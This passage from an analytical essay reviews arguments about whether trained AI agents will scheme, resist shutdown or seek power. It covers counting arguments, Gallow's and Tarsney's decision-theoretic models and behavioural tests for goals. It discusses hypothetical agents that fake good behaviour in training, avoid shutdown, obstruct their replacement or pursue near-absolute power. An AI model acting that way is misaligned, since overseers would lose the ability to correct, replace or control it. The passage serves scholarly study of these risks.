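Turner's post drew on a draft of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024), which criticises an argument about scheming that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had discussed in a report. According to that argument, an AI with almost any long-term goal might behave well in training because doing so helps it later, whereas an AI that behaves well without scheming needs fairly specific goals. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so we should expect training to produce one. This argument counts final goals rather than ways of rearranging rewards, but it infers a probability from a count of possibilities in the same way.

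Belrose and Pope answer with a parody, based on a neural network that researchers had trained to add four-digit numbers using 992 example problems. Networks trained in this way do well on problems they haven't seen, but by the logic of the counting argument, this one should almost certainly have memorised the examples and learned nothing about addition. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that get all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits. A function picked at random from these would get only about 5,000 of the remaining problems right.

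The parody closely resembles Krakovna and Kramar's proof, which swaps the rewards of states the agent has never visited. In the parody, we take a function that fits the 992 examples and swap its answers to two unseen problems. The new function fits the examples just as well, but if the original was correct addition, training is very unlikely to produce the new one.

Belrose and Pope use work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that neural networks can represent bad functions, which fit the training examples but fail on new data. Training therefore doesn't avoid these functions because networks are unable to represent them. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data. In one case the networks got nearly all their training examples right but scored below 53% on a test where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training on the same examples produced a network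 that scored 98.5%, even though many of the bad networks were close to it in their internal settings.

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule of giving every outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. It works for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. If we applied it to every angle at which a die could come to rest, we would expect dice to balance on their corners.

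The philosopher Michael Huemer restricts the indifference principle to whatever is most fundamental in explaining the outcome. Someone who thinks that an AI's goal explains its behaviour could then count goals without having to count functions, and so escape the parody. Belrose and Pope reply that talk of an AI's goal only summarises patterns in its behaviour. Belrose later explained that this reply is needed only for readers who want to keep some form of the principle.

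### Counting programs instead of functions

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger agreed that counting functions is a mistake, but said he had always meant to count settings of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the network's output. Many settings can produce the same function, and simple functions tend to have more settings that produce them than complicated functions do.

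For example, suppose every computer program is 100 bits long and equally likely. A rule that takes 40 bits to write down leaves 60 bits that can be anything, so $2^{60}$ programs implement it. A rule that takes 60 bits leaves only 40, so $2^{40}$ programs implement it. The shorter rule is therefore about a million ($2^{20}$) times as likely. Since the rule for addition is much shorter than a list of 100 million arbitrary answers, we would predict from a count of programs that the network will learn to add.

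Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, concluded that the counting argument and the argument from simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". A program that leaves its goal to be filled in at random is shorter than one that spells out "helpfulness", and almost every random filling would be a goal we don't want. He also argued that any goal is compatible with the training of a sufficiently capable AI, because whatever its goal, the AI could do best by giving the right answers until training ends. He granted that this does not apply to systems that can't scheme, such as the agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun. A network that learns to add can't scheme either, so Belrose and Pope's example shows that a bare count is unreliable but gives little evidence about which goals are likely in a system that understands its own training.

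One participant in the discussion asked what counting possible goals adds once we weight each goal by its simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the chance of heads is close to 0.6. The same person pointed out that researchers fixed the CoinRun agent by moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training levels. The agent learned to go for the coin, although countless stranger goals would also have fitted those levels.

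An opponent replied that unwanted ways of generalising still outweigh the wanted ones under any reasonable weighting, but neither side could calculate the weights. Carlsmith had already complained that these discussions are often vague about what "simplicity" means and in what sense training selects for it. Turner responded similarly to Hubinger, noting that Hubinger himself agreed that we don't understand the parameter space well enough to make such arguments effectively.

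### What the count is still good for

Belrose and Pope conclude that counting provides no evidence at all. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* is more moderate. One reader argued in its comments that a count is some evidence, just as a growing mole with blurred edges is more worrying than one without those signs, even though it should still be tested. The post's writer agreed, but thought we should give a count less weight the further it is from how developers train these systems.

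The writer noted that, of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs again and again. We would have been badly wrong to predict from that fraction that animals would lack legs. We don't yet know whether harmless goals are as easy to select for as legs.

This seems about right for the shutdown theorems as well. If we knew only that an agent had some goal in an environment the theorems cover, and had no reason to think the goal favoured one state over another, we could sensibly expect the agent to stay on. We know more than that about a trained agent, although training can leave much about its goal undetermined, as it did in CoinRun.

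More knowledge would not necessarily make shutdown more likely, either. Developers train agents to do tasks such as delivering parcels or writing code, which an agent can't do when it is off. The goals that people find useful may therefore favour staying on more often than random goals would. In Krakovna and Kramar's setting with nine rooms, if a goal that favours shutdown is only half as likely as each of its swapped versions, the guaranteed minimum probability that the agent avoids shutdown rises from 90% to about 95%. This link between usefulness and staying on is the best argument for Turner and colleagues' remark that good goals without the tendency may be hard to specify, but it depends on what developers want from their agents and has little to do with the number of permutations.

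### What would have to replace it

Turner thinks a repaired counting argument about scheming would have to estimate how much of the space of parameters leads to a scheming network. That is much harder than counting functions, because it depends on how many ways a network can implement each function and on the symmetries of its architecture. Even a good estimate might not be enough, because training starts from one setting of the parameters and adjusts it step by step rather than picking a setting at random, so some settings may be easier to reach than others.

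For shutdown, we would need to know which features of a situation a trained agent's goal responds to, since this determines whether lamps and dream states should count separately. We would also need to know how the agent generalizes to situations unlike its training, including how it values shutdown there compared with the alternatives. Thorstad similarly argues that we need assumptions about an agent's capacity to learn and its training environment before we can predict its behavior from facts about most value functions. Any proposed set of probabilities should also give the right answer in cases we can already check, such as the network that learns to add.

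Belrose and Pope mention a bias that could be a starting point. Neural networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little. Belrose and Pope take this as a reason to doubt that networks will scheme, because a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could now escape. The same bias could lead an agent to accept shutdown or to keep working, depending on its training. An agent that always switched off when asked during training would probably do so again in a building that looked slightly different. An agent that had worked throughout training and never come across an off switch would probably carry on working. Neither prediction depends much on how many rooms the building has.

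## What a rational agent with unknown desires would choose

The agents in the theorems so far collect a reward at every step, and most of them discount later rewards. Gallow and Tarsney drop both assumptions. Each imagines an agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, and asks what we could predict about its choices if we knew nothing about its final goals. An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes by the agent's own standard, weighted by how probable the option makes them. Both find some tendency to keep options open. Gallow denies that this is a tendency to seek survival, resources or power, while Tarsney thinks that most goals do favour power on some reasonable definitions.

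Neither Gallow nor Tarsney claims that real AI systems get their goals at random. Gallow assumes it for the sake of argument, and considers it a fair concern that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task. Tarsney says that future agents may have values that make them disinclined to seek power.

### Drawing desires at random

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft he posted online for comment, Gallow represents an agent's desires by giving a number to each way the world could turn out, which he calls a world. The higher the number, the better that world satisfies the agent's desires. A world includes the whole of history, so an agent's desires can be satisfied after it is gone. An agent could even want never to have existed.

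He then draws these numbers at random, under three main conditions:

- We expect the same degree of satisfaction from every world.
- A world is as likely to exceed that average by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount.
- Learning how much the agent values some worlds tells us nothing about how much it values others.

It follows that in a one-off decision between any two acts, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second (Proposition 3). Suppose the robot can either go to the garden or toss a coin to choose between the workshop and the hall. The difference in expected utility is the garden's value minus half the sum of the workshop's and the hall's. These values are independent, and each is as likely to be above average by a given amount as below it by the same amount, so the difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The same reasoning works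 for any number of worlds, whatever their probabilities.

Gallow assigns probabilities to desires but not to decisions, because he knows of no natural way to spread probability over all the decisions an agent could face. Some of his results hold in every decision, and others depend on which decision the agent faces.

### Small worlds and grand worlds

In what Gallow calls a small-world decision, the description of a world leaves out which act the agent chose, so two different acts can lead to the same world. In a grand-world decision, the description includes the choice, so different acts always lead to different worlds.

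In his example, an agent has one act for each world that is certain to bring that world about, and one further act that might bring about any of them. If the worlds are small, no desires make the uncertain act better than all the others, since the agent can choose the act that leads to the world it likes best. If the worlds are grand, the agent may also care how it got there. It might prefer not to know what the future brings, and choose the uncertain act for that reason. According to Proposition 2, which generalises this, every available act in any grand-world decision is the single best one for infinitely many possible desires.

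Gallow thinks the argument about AI needs a grand-world model. Suppose an agent mostly wants to calculate digits of pi, and is deciding whether to stop to use humanity's atoms for something else. It might prefer not to interrupt its calculations, and a small-world model could rule out that preference from the start.

### Leaving less to chance

If there are only two acts, Proposition 3 implies that the agent is equally likely to choose either. If there are three or more, the agent can be more likely to choose some acts than others, even if it is equally likely to prefer either act in any pair.

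This is because averaging pulls values towards the middle. An act certain to lead to one world has the value of that world, which may be very high or very low, while an act that could lead to any of a hundred worlds has their average value, which is rarely extreme. An act usually needs an extreme value to be the best or worst of several, so the act with the certain outcome is more often the best and also more often the worst.

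Gallow makes this precise on the further assumption that the value of each world is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. He measures how little an act $A$ leaves to chance by

$$\lVert P_A\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world $W$ if the agent chooses $A$. This is 1 for a certain outcome and gets smaller as the act spreads its probability over more worlds. Proposition 4 says that in a grand-world decision, the probability that the agent chooses an act rises with this number if nothing else changes.

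In Gallow's illustration, an agent chooses three acts about 38%, 33% and 29% of the time. Acts with one, two and four equally likely outcomes would produce these figures:

| Equally likely outcomes | $\lVert P_A\rVert$ | Chance that the act is best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 29% |

Proposition 5 says that in a grand-world decision with $n$ acts, the agent chooses any given act with probability at least $1/2^{n-1}$, even without the bell curve. This minimum is 25% for three acts, 12.5% for four, and only about 0.2% for ten, so the guarantee is very weak when there are many acts.

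Gallow counts something as a bias if the agent chooses it more often than one time in $n$, and he stresses that a more likely choice can still be unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either. His warning is fair, but the bias isn't always small. If one of ten acts has a certain outcome and each of the others spreads its probability over a vast number of worlds, the agent chooses the certain one close to half the time.

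More importantly, Gallow sees no reason to think that seeking power generally leaves less to chance. An agent that makes itself smarter cannot easily foresee what it will then decide to do. If the agent is novel and disruptive, its survival may make the future less predictable. A commenter on the draft suggested that the bias would favour eliminating other agents, since they are hard to predict. Gallow answered that even if the world were more predictable afterwards, the result of the attempt might not be, because it would depend on how people fought back.

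### Choices that lead to more choices

Gallow finds a stronger tendency when one decision leads to another. His game Take or Wait offers the agent a different prize each day. The agent can take the prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If its desires for ten prizes are drawn independently from the same distribution, the first prize is its favourite one time in ten, so it waits on the first day 90% of the time. With a hundred prizes, it waits on the first day 99% of the time.

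These are the same odds as for the far-sighted robot choosing between shutdown and several permanent rooms. If the first prize is shutdown and the others are rooms, an agent with random desires will usually prefer to stay on. Gallow's model therefore reproduces the basic shutdown result without rewards at each step, when the agent fully controls which outcome it gets. The size of the effect depends on the decision, and Gallow gives no general figure for it.

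He also checks whether the tendency depends on how an agent plans ahead, since philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should plan. A resolute agent picks the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do at each later stage and plans around that.

Sophisticated and resolute agents can behave very differently. Suppose an agent wants only paperclips, and a perfect predictor has already given it 100 if it will later hand one back. Before deciding whether to hand one back, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. A sophisticated agent of the kind Gallow considers foresees that once it knows the prediction, it will see no point in handing one back. It therefore gives up the 90, later hands one back, and ends up with 9. A resolute agent declines to give up the 90, hands one back as planned, and ends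 up with 99.

Take or Wait contains no such trap, and both kinds of agent tend to wait. Gallow argues that the resolute agent does so because most of its possible plans begin with waiting, and that the sophisticated agent does so because it compares the first prize with the best of all the later ones. There are many later prizes, so the best of them is usually better than the first.

The same comparison explains why agents tend to preserve their desires. Suppose an agent can keep its present desires and later choose between $a$ and $b$, or adopt new desires that will make it choose $a$. Even if it cares which desires it has, it is comparing the better of the two worlds where it keeps its desires with the one world where it changes them. If the values it assigns to the three worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

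*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the general claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals, on the grounds that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so does not fail to take a required means to any goal it has. In Gallow's example, however, the agent chooses while it still has its old desires, and those desires are about what happens later. If it prefers the world it would get by keeping them, changing them has lower expected utility at the time of the choice. The objection therefore needs a different account of instrumental rationality from the one Gallow uses.

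### More options without survival

In Take or Wait, random desires tend to favour acts that *allow for* more choices, but Gallow points out that such an act may not make those choices likely. In his example, Russian roulette, the agent can at each stage take a safe option that keeps it alive and ends the game, or pull the trigger with a one in six chance of death. If it pulls the trigger and survives, it faces the same choice again. Only pulling the trigger can lead to further choices, so random desires tend to favour it.

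For example, suppose the agent can pull the trigger at most twice. It can stop immediately, pull once and then stop, or pull twice. If each plan is equally likely to be best, there is a two-thirds chance that the agent pulls the trigger at least once. If we instead draw a separate value from a bell curve for each of the five ways the game can end, that chance falls to about 64%. Either way, the agent usually takes an avoidable risk of dying.

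The example shows that keeping options open and avoiding destruction can favor different choices, but Gallow had to design it so that the safe option ends all further choice. Ordinarily, an agent that avoids a risk of destruction still has many options afterwards, so staying alive also keeps its options open. Gallow's conclusion that the relationship depends on the situation is more plausible than the idea that survival and options are unrelated.

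He is similarly cautious about what keeping options open would mean for people. Humans could threaten an agent's existence, so removing them might leave it with more choices. But other thinking agents also create decisions for it, so it might face fewer choices without them. Thorstad relies on this point in his reply to Turner and colleagues, and adds that an agent could value open options, as people do, without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe.

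### Plans and first moves

Jeremy Gillen, who commented on the draft, objected that its models left out actions that put an agent in a better position later. He described an agent that acts over a million steps and can improve its technology early on. He thought most random desires would favour doing so, because it gives the agent more control over the later state of the world.

Gallow answered that two biases work in opposite directions. If gaining power allows more choices later, more plans will begin with gaining power, which makes the agent more likely to choose it. But those plans may also be less predictable, which makes each of them less likely to be the best. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in Gillen's environment. He was confident only of Proposition 3, that for a resolute agent, given any two complete plans, each is as likely as the other to be better. He told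 another reader that random desires are therefore as likely to favour any given self-preserving plan as any given alternative.

Gillen replied that this was the wrong lesson to draw from the proposition, because we usually want to know how likely the best plan is to *begin* with a particular action. In Take or Wait with ten prizes, "take the first prize" and "wait, then take the fourth" are equally likely to be the better of the two, but nine of the ten plans begin with waiting. Similarly, if 99 plans involve survival and one involves shutdown, the chance of survival can be 99% even when the odds between any two plans are equal.

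The objection is correct, and Gallow's discussion of Take or Wait already reflects it. It matters most for the items on Bostrom's list that Gallow rejects. Resources and technology are useful because of what an agent can do with them later, so comparing two complete plans is a poor test of whether agents will tend to acquire them.

In the same reply, Gillen suggested changing his environment to remove both biases Gallow had described. In the changed version, everything is predictable, and better technology makes each of the agent's actions ten times as powerful without adding new ones. He still expected most random desires to favour the technology.

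Whether a rational agent with unknown desires would choose more power depends on whether it values similar outcomes similarly. Suppose a dial starts at 0. An ordinary tool can turn it to −1 or +1, and a more powerful tool can turn it to −10 or +10. If the agent values each reading independently, the more powerful tool is the better choice only half the time, because each tool offers two readings. But if the agent wants the dial as high as possible, or as low as possible, the more powerful tool is always better.

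Gillen's proposal used desires that vary smoothly in this way, whereas Gallow's third condition requires every world's value to be independent. Two other commenters objected that an agent will normally place similar values on similar worlds. Gallow replied to a critic that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of, and asked what should replace it. Smooth desires seem more realistic than independent ones, but they require an assumption about which outcomes count as similar. As with the rooms, lamps and dream states, we would need to learn that about the agent.

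### Tarsney's random agents

Tarsney assumes less about how goals are drawn. His agent moves through a finite decision tree of choices and chance events, with at least three possible final outcomes. It assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. The agent receives no rewards along the way, but the description of an outcome can include what happened earlier.

A utility function counts as randomly generated if its distribution meets three conditions:

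- Swapping the utilities of different outcomes never makes an assignment more or less likely.
- Every region of possible utility assignments has some probability, however small.
- The chance that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero, because such an agent would have no goals to speak of.

Unlike Gallow, he does not require utilities to be independent, or equally likely to lie above and below the average. He counts a result only if it holds for every distribution that meets the conditions.

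He uses this to define three strengths of instrumental convergence. Suppose an agent must choose between two positions, and one ranks higher by some standard, such as power. The standard is weakly convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower-ranked one, strictly convergent if it is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if it always does so with probability 1.

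### Four ways to have more power

From any position, an agent can bring about certain lotteries, which assign probabilities to the final outcomes. In Tarsney's sense, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He defines "wider" in four ways.

| Relation | The agent has more power in position X than in Y if, from X, it can bring about... | What holds for random agents |
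|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | every lottery available from Y, and at least one more | They are more likely to choose X |
| Interiority | every lottery available from Y, and every small variation on it | They are certain to choose X |
| Permuted inclusion | every lottery available from Y after we relabel the outcomes, and at least one more | They are at least as likely to choose X |
| Permuted interiority | every lottery available from Y after we relabel the outcomes, and every small variation on it | They are more likely to choose X |

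The four rows correspond to Propositions 1 to 4. Inclusion and permuted interiority are strictly convergent, interiority is absolutely convergent, and permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent.

Under inclusion, the agent can do everything from X that it could do from Y, so X can never be worse. X also offers an additional lottery, which is the best one for some goals. The agent has some probability of having those goals, so X has an advantage overall. The advantage isn't certain, because many agents will have no use for the additional lottery.

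Interiority removes that exception. Suppose the best lottery available from Y gives three outcomes probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. From X, an agent can also adjust these probabilities slightly in any direction, for example to 41%, 30% and 29%. Unless it values all three outcomes equally, it therefore does better from X by shifting probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

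Such an agent will therefore accept at least a small risk to reach the stronger position. For example, if X raises its best achievable expected utility from 0.6 to 0.7, it should accept up to a one in seven risk of an outcome worth 0.

We can use the permuted versions to compare positions that lead to different outcomes. But an agent may prefer the position that gives it less power under permuted interiority. Suppose Y gives three outcomes fixed probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, while X lets the agent choose any lottery close to 20%, 60% and 20%. Swapping the first two outcomes turns Y's lottery into the one at the centre of X's options, so X gives more power. An agent that cares only about the first outcome will still choose Y, because that outcome has a 60% chance at Y and only about a 20% chance at X.

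### Survival, information and resources

Tarsney uses these relations to derive several of the goals that Omohundro and Bostrom proposed. An agent that no longer exists can do nothing, so only one lottery is available to it. If it had survived, it could have produced the same lottery by doing nothing. Survival therefore gives the agent that lottery plus any others it can produce by acting, which makes survival a special case of power by inclusion. It usually also satisfies interiority.

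Free information works in a similar way. An agent that learns something new can always ignore it and act as it would have before, so it loses no lotteries and may gain some. But money, energy and computing power satisfy interiority only if they help with every possible goal, which Tarsney admits is quite an idealisation.

The argument for survival also relies on the idealised assumption that death and doing nothing lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. An idle robot still takes up space, and its operators may treat it differently from one that is off. More importantly, the robot may care whether it is on. If it values being off for its own sake, staying on and doing nothing doesn't give it what it wants. It could switch itself off later, but that is the same outcome only if the timing doesn't matter to it.

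### A counterexample with three outcomes

Permuted inclusion is the closest of the four to the relation Turner and colleagues use, in which one set of options contains a relabelled copy of another. Tarsney uses a small example to show why permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent. An agent can go up, where it gets a single lottery, or down, where it can choose between two.

| Option | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
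|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2, the lottery available after going up becomes the first lottery available after going down. Going down also offers a second lottery, so it gives more power by permuted inclusion.

All three lotteries give outcome 3 the same probability, so the choice depends only on the other two. Going up is worth more than the first lottery by

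$$\tfrac{1}{6}\big(u(o_1)-u(o_2)\big)$$

and more than the second by twice as much, where $u(o_1)$ and $u(o_2)$ are the utilities of outcomes 1 and 2. An agent that prefers outcome 1 therefore goes up, and one that prefers outcome 2 goes down. These preferences are equally likely, so the additional option has no effect on how often random agents go down. Only agents that would have gone down anyway have a use for it.

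### Why no ranking by power is complete

In many choices, none of the four relations applies. In Gallow's Russian roulette, the safe option has one certain outcome, while an agent that pulls the trigger can't make any outcome certain, even if the outcomes are relabelled. But the safe option can't reproduce the various lotteries available to an agent that pulls the trigger. Neither position therefore has more power than the other on any of Tarsney's definitions.

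We could try to fill such gaps by giving each position a number. Tarsney considers taking every possible set of outcomes, finding the highest probability the agent could give it, and averaging these probabilities. He requires that random agents always be more likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions, and equally likely to choose either if they tie. Proposition 5 shows that neither this measure nor any other can rank all positions and meet that requirement.

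The proof uses a choice between protecting against one outcome and promoting one. With three outcomes, the options are:

- Protection: the agent rules out one outcome, and each of the other two has a probability of 1/2.
- Promotion: the agent gives one outcome a probability of 3/5, and each of the other two has a probability of 1/5.

Protection scores higher than promotion on Tarsney's measure, at about 0.69 against 0.65. But whether agents choose protection depends on what they desire. An easy-to-please agent values two of the outcomes at 1 and the third at 0. Protection lets it rule out the bad outcome, so protection is worth 1 to it and promotion only 4/5. A hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0, so protection is worth 1/2 to it and promotion 3/5.

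A distribution can treat all three outcomes alike and satisfy Tarsney's other conditions whether it almost always produces easy-to-please agents or almost always produces hard-to-please ones. Nearly every agent would choose protection under one of these distributions and promotion under the other, so no fixed ranking of the two options can be right for both.

We can make a prediction if we know more about the distribution. When each utility is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, protection is best for exactly two thirds of agents, those for whom the middle outcome is more than a third of the way from the worst to the best. The proposition therefore shows only that we can't predict such choices from ignorance about goals alone. The same limit applies to POWER, which we can calculate for a position only once we have chosen a distribution.

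### Near-absolute power

Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence is more informative about an agent with a good chance of gaining almost complete control. Absolute power would be the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An easy-to-please agent could use it to avoid the one outcome it dislikes, and a hard-to-please agent could use it to get the only outcome it likes. Absolute power is therefore at least as good as any other position, whatever the agent wants.

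Perfect control is unrealistic, but the argument works almost as well without it. If an agent can make any outcome it chooses 99% likely, its expected utility is at least 99% of the utility of its favourite outcome. Small gaps in its control therefore make the position only slightly less appealing.

Even so, some attempts to gain control aren't worthwhile. Put the agent's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, and suppose that an attempt at absolute power brings the best outcome if it succeeds and the worst if it fails. The expected value of the attempt then equals its probability of success. An agent that can expect 0.9 without trying needs a chance of success above 90%, while one that can expect only 0.1 needs a chance above 10%. Tarsney similarly says that near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or the drawbacks of pursuing it are very large.

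He contrasts this with a future in which AI agents, like people today, live among many others and have no hope of anything like absolute power. Seeking power would then be risky and would rule out some attractive alternatives, such as a quiet private life. Convergence might be of fairly little use in predicting what those agents would do. The exception therefore depends on how capable the agents become and how much competition they face, and we cannot learn either from decision theory.

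### Why Gallow and Tarsney disagree

Gallow and Tarsney disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how agents' goals are distributed. Suppose an agent must choose between outcome 1 for certain and an even chance of outcome 2 or 3. Under Gallow's Proposition 3, agents with randomly drawn goals choose each option half the time. Tarsney's conditions also allow a distribution in which nearly all agents are hard to please, and about two thirds of those agents would choose the gamble. If nearly all were easy to please, about two thirds would choose the certain outcome. Gallow rules out both distributions by assuming that values are as likely to be above average as below it. This assumption makes his predictions more definite, but not knowing an agent's goals doesn't require us to make it.

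The difference between small and grand worlds matters more. Tarsney's argument for survival assumes that an agent could reach the same outcomes by staying alive as by dying. In a grand-world decision it never could, because each outcome includes the choice the agent made. Inclusion and interiority therefore never apply to two options in the same decision. Permuted interiority also fails, because the agent would have to be able to give some probability to every outcome, including those its choice rules out. Only permuted inclusion is left, and it guarantees no more than weak convergence. Absolute power also becomes impossible, since a robot that has turned right, for example, can no longer bring about a world in which it turned left.

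Tarsney considers agents with preferences about their own actions, such as an aversion to seeking power. He accepts that if agents can have such preferences, no goal is absolutely convergent. But he argues that if we know nothing about an agent, we have no more reason to expect an aversion to power-seeking than an attraction to it, so the weaker kinds of convergence may still hold.

Suppose more power would raise an agent's expected utility by 0.1, and the agent also likes or dislikes the act of seeking power by some amount, drawn evenly between −0.2 and 0.2. It then seeks power 75% of the time. If the range is −1 to 1, it does so 55% of the time. Gallow's independence assumption goes further, because it treats the value of getting the workshop by one route as completely unrelated to the value of getting the same workshop by another. The usual benefit of having the workshop therefore disappears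 from the comparison.

Gallow is right that an agent can care about how it gets what it wants, and a model that excludes this will exaggerate convergence. But treating every difference in route as a completely new outcome seems to understate it. A delivery robot that wants parcels to arrive will probably care much more about the parcels than about which corridor it used. For goals like this, Tarsney's results should hold approximately, even though his exact relations do not apply.

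The two analyses also allow different inferences from keeping options open to seeking power. On Gallow's account, we can expect random agents to favour acts that allow more choices later, other things being equal, but we have to examine the particular decision before concluding that they will favour survival or resources. Tarsney defines having more power as having a wider range of lotteries to choose from, so the inference needs no further step when his relations apply. However, they often don't apply, and his definition doesn't mention people.

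Thorstad concludes from Gallow's results that we cannot expect agents to seek power in any problematic sense without more substantive assumptions about them. Tarsney's fifth proposition supports a similar conclusion for the many choices that his relations leave unranked. Where the relations do apply, Gallow and Tarsney differ about how high a probability of power-seeking would be worrying. Gallow repeatedly warns that agents may be unlikely to make a choice even if they are biased toward it, while Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent "would be more than enough to worry about". Neither analysis estimates that chance, which would require evidence about the agent's actual goals and situation.

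## Acting to gain power and having power as a goal

Gallow's and Tarsney's agents always choose the option with the highest expected utility, so when one seeks power, it does so because it expects the power to help. As Tarsney notes, this is an assumption about how the agent reasons about means, and it doesn't specify the agent's final goals. Developers can't assume that a trained system reasons this way. A robot that picks up a key might be working out how to deliver more parcels, following a routine that earned reward in the past, or taking the key because it wants keys. All three explanations fit the action, but they imply different behaviour when circumstances change.

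### Testing for a goal

Suppose a delivery robot works in an office building where a master key is kept in the basement. Fetching the key takes 30 minutes but saves 2 minutes on each delivery. With 100 deliveries to make, the robot saves 170 minutes overall, but with five it loses 20. In training it always had 100 deliveries a day, and it learned to fetch the key every morning.

Watching the robot on those mornings shows that it tends to gain power, since the key would help with many things an agent might want to do in the building, but it doesn't show that the key is an instrumental goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy as planning towards its goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to outcomes the policy favours. A robot that meets this standard fetches the key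 because it predicts faster deliveries, while a robot with a fixed routine fetches it without making that prediction. To tell the two robots apart, we have to change what the key is useful for.

| Situation | Fixed routine | Key as a means | Key as an end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 deliveries, key on its hook | Fetches it | Fetches it | Fetches it |
| No more deliveries, key on its hook | Fetches it | Leaves it | Fetches it |
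| No more deliveries, key moved elsewhere | Goes to the empty hook | Does nothing | Looks for it |

An agent drops an instrumental goal once that goal no longer helps it achieve its final goal. Ngo and colleagues cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", and point out that survival is useful to a coffee-fetching robot only until it has fetched the coffee.

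This test is harder to run with power than with coffee, because a planning agent can usually find some future use for power. The robot might fetch the key on a quiet day in case tomorrow is busy. To rule this out, we would have to tell it that it will never make another delivery, and be confident that it believed us. We could also offer to have someone else make all the remaining deliveries if the robot gives up the key. A robot that cares only about deliveries should accept, while one that values the key for its own sake might refuse.

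Looking inside the system can also help. Ngo and colleagues describe PlaNet, an agent that uses one learned model to predict what will happen next and another to predict the reward. It scores many possible sequences of actions with these models before it acts, so we know where to look for anything like a goal. Many other agents are a single network with no separate parts for prediction and evaluation. Some of these still learn to predict the results of their actions, as agents in a simple car-racing game did, but we don't yet know how far such networks plan towards goals.

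### Survival without influence, and influence without survival

In the shutdown models, an agent that switches off loses all its options, so surviving looks much the same as gaining power. Outside the models, an agent can do one without the other.

An office assistant program could avoid shutdown just by doing its job well. Its operators keep it running because they like the results, and it never disobeys them or acquires anything. The program might be helpful in order to keep running, or its survival might only be a side effect of being helpful. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, an online essay, argues more generally that training constrains a model's motivations less tightly than its actions. We would learn more about the program's motives if the operators decided to replace it despite its good work, because a program that cared about being helpful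 could assist with the handover, while one that wanted to survive would have a reason to obstruct it.

Suppose the program has spent a year gaining control of the office's budget and suppliers, and its operators plan to replace it with a faster version that has the same goals. If the program cares only about results, it should accept shutdown and hand that control to the new version, because it sought influence as a means to those results and its own survival no longer helps achieve them.

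Sharadin asks what it means to promote a goal. On probability-based accounts, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than it would otherwise be, so whether the program's survival promotes its goal depends on what would happen if it were shut down. Its survival makes good results more likely if nothing would replace it, but less likely if a better successor would. Even if survival helps with most goals in most situations, that gives this program no reason to resist shutdown.

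An agent with a short horizon can avoid shutdown without gaining power. If the robot cares only about deliveries before noon and has a handful left at eleven, the master key isn't worth the detour. The robot still has a reason to avoid being switched off before noon.

However, developers may not be able to rely on short horizons. Ngo and colleagues expect capable systems to learn goals that extend beyond the tasks they trained on, partly because "follow instructions" may be simpler to represent than "follow instructions up to a particular time step". They mention that InstructGPT, a language model OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. This is reasonable evidence that goals or habits can carry over to new settings, but much weaker evidence that goals will extend further into the future, since answering in French doesn't require the model to care about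 anything later in time.

An agent could also dislike holding power. Tarsney mentions an intrinsic aversion to power as one of the final goals that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee, but the orthogonality thesis doesn't rule it out. A robot with this aversion would stay on and leave the key on its hook. But it might ask another robot to carry the key and open the doors, which would give it most of the benefit without having to hold power itself. Ngo and colleagues raise a similar worry about an agent that wants both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, a wide enough search for ways to make money will probably find some that it considers honest and we don't.

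In *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson go further and propose building agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. Developers would get useful work from such an agent by making shutdown depend on finishing a task. The delivery robot would then fetch the master key after all, because the key would help it finish and shut down sooner. It would seek power as a means to being shut down, not to survive.

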